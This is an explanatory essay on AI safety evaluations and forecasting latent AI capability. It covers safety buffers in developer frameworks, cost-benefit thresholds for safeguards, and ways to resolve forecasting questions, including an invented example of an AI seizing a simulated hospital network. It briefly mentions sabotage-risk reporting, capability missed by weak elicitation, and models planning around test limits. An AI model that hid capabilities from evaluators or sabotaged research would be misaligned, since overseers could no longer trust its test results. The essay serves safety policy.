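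### How large a safety margin has to be

Developers can also act early by building a safety margin into their tests. They can set a warning level below the real threshold, repeat the tests before a model has had time to improve much, or assume that someone will later get better performance from the model than the testers did.

These choices depend on one another. Suppose a warning goes off when a model is still a factor of 6 in effective compute short of the threshold, and the developer tests again each time effective compute has grown fourfold. A model that only just avoids the warning will be about

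6 / 4 = 1.5

times short of the threshold at the next test. The warning therefore comes in time, but the remaining factor of 1.5 has to cover everything the testers failed to elicit.

The AI Security Institute estimates that better elicitation can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute. If the testers had missed all of that gain, the warning level would have to be 20 (4 × 5) to 80 (4 × 20) times below the threshold. Competent testers will already have captured some of the gain, so these are upper estimates, but a buffer of 6 is adequate only if they have captured most of it.

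Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer, which the company dropped in October 2024. Anthropic (2026), a page that records the policy's history, lists the company's lapses in the first year. Anthropic had not explicitly designed the tests in one area to establish the buffer, and its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal.

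The new version instead required testers to match the effort they expected from attackers and to estimate informally how much capability further improvements would add. Anthropic also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests. This trades frequency for thoroughness, but a careful test every six months may find more than a rushed one every three.

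A reporting interval fixed in months provides less protection when progress speeds up. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, with extra analysis for significantly more capable models. At the policy's example rate of ninefold growth a year, effective compute triples in six months. If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows ninefold in six months, which would exceed the old buffer.

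Google DeepMind can adjust its safety margin. Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run early-warning tests often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. The company's current framework allows more frequent tests, or different warning levels, if progress suggests that the "safety buffer" is too small. The company can also reset a warning level that a model has triggered, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable.

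Resetting the level makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy. Someone could also reset it to avoid an inconvenient warning, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis that considers the update an improvement overall, criticizes the framework more broadly for still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

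The framework treats later elicitation differently for misuse and for AI research. For misuse, Google DeepMind assumes that other people may try much harder than its testers to elicit a capability, so its tests have to be conservative. But it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does itself, so it can use its own progress as evidence of how much its models help, provided that nobody steals or publishes the models.

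### When a small chance is enough

A simple rule connects the three standards. Let *P* be the probability that the model has the capability, *L* the loss that the safeguards would avoid if it does, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. The developer should act when

*P* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently when *P* > *C* / *L*.

If the safeguards cost 1 unit and would avoid a loss of 20 units, the developer should apply them when the model has more than a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of having the capability.

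A negative test can therefore justify opposite decisions, depending on how likely the test was to find the capability. This table uses the calculation for failed tests from Section 7:

| Chance before the test | Test's sensitivity | Chance after a negative result | Expected loss avoided | Act at a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 4.3% | 0.9 | No |
| 10% | 90% | 1.1% | 0.2 | No |
| 30% | 60% | 14.6% | 2.9 | Yes |
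| 30% | 90% | 4.1% | 0.8 | No |
| 50% | 60% | 28.6% | 5.7 | Yes |
| 50% | 90% | 9.1% | 1.8 | Yes |

With a starting estimate of 30%, the decision changes when the test's sensitivity exceeds about 88%. If a developer reports only that "the model failed our test" and leaves out the sensitivity, readers can't tell whether the failure is reassuring enough.

A strict demonstration standard is equivalent to a very high probability cut-off. Someone who waits until they are 95% sure before adding safeguards acts as if the loss were only about 1.05 times the cost of the safeguards (1 / 0.95). That may be reasonable for a minor nuisance, but not for a pandemic. A strict rule-out standard, which demands action at any probability above zero, makes sense only if the safeguards are free or the loss is unlimited.

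The expectation standard matters because safeguards take time to build. Suppose the chance that a developer's best model has the capability is 3% now and will be 12% in three months, and the safeguards take three months to prepare. The developer doesn't need to restrict today's model, since 3% is below the cut-off. But it should start preparing the safeguards now, because it will need them when the chance reaches 12%.

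The loss in the formula, *L*, is only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If the full harm would be 40 and the safeguards prevent half of it, *L* is 20. If attackers can easily bypass the safeguards, which then prevent only a tenth of the harm, *L* falls to 4 and the cut-off rises to 25%. Precaution can therefore look wasteful only because the safeguards are poor. This is one reason the missing level of assurance in OpenAI's framework matters.

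### Why people will still disagree

The formula depends on a probability that well-informed people may disagree about. In the table, a test with 60% sensitivity leads to action if the starting estimate was 30% but not if it was 10%, and no test result shows which estimate was right. The size of the loss is just as uncertain. Someone who thinks the loss is 100 should act once the probability reaches 1%, while someone who thinks the loss is 5 should wait until 20%.

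The company doing the calculation also has an interest in the result. It pays for the safeguards and the delay, while most of the harm from a pandemic or a large cyberattack would fall on other people. If a company would bear only a quarter of a loss of 20, its private cut-off is

1 / (0.25 × 20) = 0.20.

The company would then release the model in the 14.6% row without safeguards, although society's expected benefit from adding them is almost three times their cost. It could do this in good faith and without misreporting a test.

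Acting on small probabilities means that most alarms will be false. If the probability of harm is exactly at a 5% cut-off, 19 out of 20 precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary, and the policy's benefits will only just match the burden it imposes. Insurance works the same way, but such a policy is hard to keep up in a company where each false alarm delays a product or blocks a biologist's legitimate question. If staff and governments stop taking the alarms seriously, later alarms will prevent less harm.

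False alarms matter less when a safety measure imposes little burden or can be reversed. A 2% probability that a model has the capability may justify closer monitoring, even if it doesn't justify withholding the model. Publishing a model's parameters can't be undone, so a developer that plans to publish them should want stronger evidence that the capability is absent than one that can still change its safeguards after release.

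If companies presume that every new model is over a threshold, the threshold stops distinguishing between models. Anthropic came close to this in February 2026 with an earlier threshold for automated AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out "is becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would have liked. So it had promised to report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was sensible because the work got done without an argument over whether a model had crossed the threshold, but it also meant that the answer no longer determined whether Anthropic wrote the report. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

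The new threshold has also been hard to define precisely. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In November it declared that the threshold had been met.

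## Which rules would treat latent capability more fairly?

People who write forecasting questions face the same difficulty Anthropic had in defining its threshold. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include the "Clairvoyance Test", named after the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Someone who could see the future should be able to say definitively whether the question's criteria had been met. A question about latent capability fails this test, because even someone who saw everything that happened until 2030 wouldn't know whether a model could have done a task nobody gave it.

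Most of the proposed fixes either create an observable event, such as a test, or appoint someone to give an opinion.

### Splitting the question

The simplest repair replaces one question with three: whether a system that could do the task exists, whether anyone has got it to do the task (even in private), and whether the public has evidence of this. The answers should fit together:

P(public evidence) = P(exists) × P(someone succeeds, if it exists) × P(they publish, if they succeed).

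A forecast can ask separately whether a capability will exist by a deadline and whether there will be public evidence of it by then. This keeps a disagreement about secrecy from hiding a disagreement about technology. The difference between the two answers also gives the probability that the capability will be latent at the deadline, which the surveys of AI researchers couldn't measure. For example, a group that gives 80% for existence and 30% for public evidence sees a 50% chance of latent capability.

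But only the question about public evidence can reliably resolve on time, because the other two need a test, a later disclosure or a judge. Metaculus can show related questions on one page as a "question group", but it scores each one independently and doesn't require consistent answers.

Forecasters have tried something similar for vague concepts. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* mentions at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" and praises an approach from CSET, a think tank, that combines several overlapping questions into an index. Averaging the three answers here would be a mistake, because we want to know how they differ.

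### Forecasts conditional on a test

Another fix is to score a forecast only if somebody runs the test, which Metaculus's conditional pairs allow. The parent question could be whether anyone will run the test by the deadline, and the child question whether an AI will pass it by then. If nobody runs the test, Metaculus annuls the forecast that assumed somebody would, so no one is penalised for the missing result.

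The trouble is that people often run public tests because they expect a success. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model could pass, and its developer finds out privately. The developer then arranges a public test 80% of the time if the model would pass and 10% of the time if it wouldn't:

P(pass, if tested) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 89%.

A forecaster who says 50% is right about the model but expects a Brier score about 0.15 worse than one who says 89%. The error reverses if sceptics run most of the tests and pick tasks they expect models to fail. Resolving every untested question as "ambiguous" has the same flaw, because it also leaves those questions unscored.

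The general problem is well known in debates about futarchy, the idea of choosing policies with prediction markets. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* illustrates it with vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels have lower death rates, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, so those rates don't show what taking vitamin D would do.

Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed futarchy, accepts that the bias exists. *Decision Selection Bias* gives the example of a company deciding whether to fire its chief executive. If the board knows more than the speculators, its decision reveals information about the company. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he recommends letting people with inside information trade and announcing when the decision will be made. For an AI test, this would mean letting employees who have seen private results bet on the outcome. The price would then already reflect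 what they know, but it would also leak the results, which few developers would allow.

Conditional questions are also a nuisance to run because, as Alexander notes, markets have to refund everyone's money when the condition fails. AI forecasters could answer such questions cheaply, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's tests around late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The Institute is now studying the problem with the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

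### Paying for the test

Anyone who keeps a copy of an AI model can later run a test that nobody ran at the time. SecureBio did this when it gave its virology test to a model from the previous year. The organiser of a forecasting question could commit to such a test in advance by setting money aside when the question opens. When it closes, the organiser would pay testers to try the best models that existed by the deadline.

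This rule largely removes the error from missing tests, except for models that developers keep to themselves. A "no" might still reflect the testers' lack of skill. The tests are also expensive. ARC Prize's standard run of GPT-6 Astra cost $26,000, and at that price 50 questions would cost $1.3 million.

*Replication Markets* (2020) has a solution for a similar problem, predicting which scientific studies will hold up when nobody can afford to repeat them all. The organiser chooses studies at random, gives every study some chance of selection, and multiplies the payoffs by the inverse of that chance. If the organiser can afford to test five of the 50 AI capabilities, each has a 10% chance, and forecasters get ten times the normal payoff on the five:

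0.1 × 10 × normal payoff = normal payoff.

Forecasters then have a reason to take all 50 questions seriously. Without this rule, they might work only on the questions they expected the organiser to choose. If the choice depended on their forecasts, they might also distort those forecasts to get favourable questions tested.

The cost falls to $130,000, but luck matters more because nine out of ten good forecasts earn nothing. The organiser will also sometimes pay for a test whose result everybody already expects. In markets that guide decisions, the equivalent problem is that random choice sometimes forces the organiser to pick an option that forecasters think is worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking about a proxy instead, which lets the organiser choose without randomness. For AI, the organiser might always run a short, cheap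 version of the test as the proxy, but this would miss abilities that appear only in long runs.

### A panel with an effort budget

The forecaster Nuño Sempere has proposed using "resolution councils" (see Section 2) when no source can settle a question. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, relies on them for several estimates, such as the share of patents for designs generated mainly by AI. For the question of when AI will write a paper that a good humanities journal could publish, the list suggests accepting a credible expert's view on whether the journal "could" publish the paper.

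Metaculus uses resolution councils too, but only for questions that might be in the top 1% by impact. Its guidelines normally rule out any question that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Five panelists spending three hours each would do 60 times as much work. The guidelines also bar authors from judging their own questions, which Pfau did on Manifold. However, the panel for the older question about weakly general AI includes that question's author.

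A panel can recognise a capability that nobody has demonstrated, but its members may know no more than the forecasters who have to predict its ruling. *AI safety forecasting questions* acknowledges that the council for one of its own questions "wouldn't necessarily have more information than other forecasters".

A stated effort budget makes disagreements about latent capability easier to settle. If panelists have to decide whether two engineers could get an existing model to do a task in four weeks with $50,000 of computing, they may still disagree, but a test could show who is right. The organiser could pay for that test when the panel is badly split. Resolving the question to the panelists' average probability, instead of by majority vote, would also prevent one person's change of mind from turning a no into a yes.

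### Reopening old questions

Suppose a forecasting question had asked whether any AI model would be better than the median virologist at laboratory problems by the end of 2024. In January 2025, a judge would have had no test result showing this and might well have said no. Three months later, SecureBio's results showed that a model from February 2024 met that standard.

Metaculus sometimes changes a resolution, but only if it was wrong "given the information available at the time". A "no" would therefore stand even if later evidence showed that the model had the capability before the deadline. Metaculus does allow a question to plan for a second ruling, for example when an election is called early and the final count disagrees. A question about capability could likewise have a provisional ruling at the deadline and a final one two years later. If the ruling changed from "no" to "yes", the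 Brier score of a forecaster who had said 80% would improve from 0.64 to 0.04.

This is less necessary for questions that ask for a date, because Metaculus scores them on when the criteria were met, even if the evidence arrives later.

Reopening resolved questions also introduces a bias. Later evidence can show that an old model had an ability, but it can hardly ever show that no model did, so nearly all the changes will be from no to yes. Testers in 2027 will have better methods than anyone had in 2024, so the rule has to limit them to 2024 tools. Otherwise they will credit old models with abilities that nobody could have elicited at the time. Forecasters also have to wait years for a final score, and by then the model may no longer be available.

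### Four changes to safety evaluations

Developers can publish a curve showing scores at several levels of effort instead of one, as AISI has done for time horizons on hacking tasks. The whole curve need not cost much more than its most expensive point. If testers record how many tokens the model had used when it solved each task, one long run also gives the results for every lower token limit, provided the model doesn't plan around the limit it is given. Measuring the effect of better tools or further training requires separate runs. Publishing a curve has two drawbacks: readers may extrapolate too far from it, and attackers can use it to estimate how much they would have to spend to succeed.

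One rule would have developers **report the best outside result** beside their own. If Anthropic had printed METR's much higher score for Sonnet 3.6 beside its own, readers would have suspected that Anthropic's score for the next model was also too low. Following this rule takes almost no effort. But the best of many outside scores will be partly due to luck, some outsiders will have used hints, and a new model has no outside results yet. Entry rules like those of ARC Prize's community leaderboard address some of these problems.

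**Independent testers should be able to rerun the tests.** They need a version of the model without safety training, access to the model's written reasoning and permission to fine-tune the model. Rerunning the tests guards against careless testing and selective reporting. METR's work at Anthropic was only a partial trial of this, since METR didn't run the unreleased models itself, and even that took months of staff time. Giving testers this much access also gives more people a chance to leak or steal a model, and testers who depend on a developer's permission may hesitate to criticise that developer.

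**Developers could deposit confidential results with an auditor.** The deposit would be a file containing the result, the model version and the records of the run. The developer would also publish the file's digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents, but when the auditor releases the file, anyone can check that it is the one the developer deposited.

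With such a record, a question about whether AI had found a weakness in important cryptography by 1 October 2026 could have stayed open until the auditor was free to reveal the date. The closest existing arrangements are METR's reading of passages that Anthropic redacted and California's rule that companies must keep unredacted documents for five years.

A deposit date proves only that the file existed by then, so the auditor also has to check the result. A company could also deposit ten contradictory files and later open the most flattering one. To prevent this, the auditor should publish the number of deposits and eventually open them all.

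### One question rewritten as three

One example is the question "Will an AI take control of a simulated hospital network by the end of 2027?" The simulation and numbers are invented. The effort budget is two engineers for four weeks and $5,000 of computing for each of ten runs, using tools available by the deadline. The engineers may not retrain the model or tell it where the network is weak. Success means taking control in at least three of the ten runs.

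| Question, as of 31 December 2027 | How it resolves |
|---|---|
| Does a system exist that would succeed within the budget? | By a paid test of public models and the auditor's records, or by a panel's average probability if these don't settle it; provisionally in March 2028 and finally in December 2029 |
| Has anyone succeeded within the budget, even in private? | By the auditor's records, opened by December 2029 |
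| Can the public examine evidence of a success? | By what is public on the day |

Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in September 2027. In November its testers take control of the network in four of ten runs at $5,000 each, and in none of ten runs at $500. The laboratory deposits the results with the auditor and publishes them in June 2028. The first two questions therefore resolve yes and the third resolves no.

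Two forecasters, Ruth and Omar, answered all three questions in early 2027:

| Question | Outcome | Ruth's forecast | Ruth's Brier score | Omar's forecast | Omar's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Someone succeeded | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 35% | 0.42 |
| Public evidence | No | 30% | 0.09 | 30% | 0.09 |

Under a demonstration rule, both of them would have scored 0.09 on the original question. The split questions show that Ruth was more accurate about the technology. She may have been lucky, and because the three answers are closely linked, they are much weaker evidence of skill than three unrelated forecasts would be.

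In December 2027, before the laboratory publishes anything, a health regulator has to decide whether hospitals should disconnect some of their equipment. Disconnecting it would cost 10 units and avoid an expected loss of 20 if the capability exists, so the regulator should act if the probability that it exists is above 50%. Ruth and Omar's average forecast for existence is 60%, which favours acting, but a regulator who used their 30% average for public evidence would wait.

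The laboratory has better evidence than either forecast provides. Each run costs $5,000 and four in ten succeed, so a success costs about $12,500 on average, which a criminal gang hoping for a ransom could easily afford. The laboratory should add safeguards before releasing the model, even though the question about public evidence is about to resolve no. If it plans to publish the model's parameters, it should also test what retraining adds, since attackers won't be limited to the question's effort budget.

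### Why scores and precautions need different rules

The regulator needs to protect hospitals before 2029, while Ruth and Omar can wait until then for a final score. Wrongly marking a forecaster down does about as much harm as wrongly marking one up, but an unnecessary precaution and a missed attack can do vastly different amounts of harm.

A rule that counts only demonstrated capabilities can be fair for ranking forecasters who know about it in advance, as long as nobody reads their answers as estimates of what AI can do. The probability that a capability exists, however uncertain, is usually a better starting point for deciding on precautions than whether it has been demonstrated.

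Using forecasts to guide precautions can also make them a worse measure of forecasting skill. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* points out that people may respond to a forecast of high risk by reducing the risk, which makes the forecast look wrong. A question about what would happen without precautions can't be resolved once somebody takes them. Questions about whether a capability exists mostly avoid this problem. Disconnecting hospital equipment may prevent an attack, but it doesn't change whether the model can take over the simulation.

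### What the extra rules cost

The main objection to these repairs is that people may not bother to forecast on the resulting questions. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* distinguishes questions that are ambiguous, questions that miss what the asker wants to know, and questions too dull to attract forecasters. Splitting a question helps it capture what the asker wants to know but can make it duller, which matters especially on a site like Metaculus, where people forecast mainly out of interest or a wish to help.

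Suppose a community has time for 3,000 forecasts. It can give 30 to each of 100 simple questions, or 10 to each part of 100 three-part questions. If forecasters' errors are independent, the three-part format increases the random error in each average by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

Elaborate rules also discourage people from writing questions. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* agrees that the average Manifold market is far too vague, but argues that many people would never ask a question if they had to be as precise as Metaculus requires. The commenter adds that precise rules fairly often lead to a resolution most people consider a technicality. Each extra condition in the hospital question makes such a resolution more likely.

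AI may reduce some of these costs. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to write and resolve large numbers of questions. AI forecasters can also answer three versions of the same question without the boredom a person might feel. But software that looks up answers can't find the result of a test that nobody has run, so running the tests, the most expensive part, still has to be paid for.

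For most questions, a plain demonstration rule with a clear deadline is probably good enough. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* argues that forecasts are more valuable when somebody commissions them to inform a particular decision. It also makes sense to reserve a budget, a panel and a paid test for questions tied to such a decision. The hospital question qualifies because the regulator would act on a forecast of 60% and wait on a forecast of 30%.
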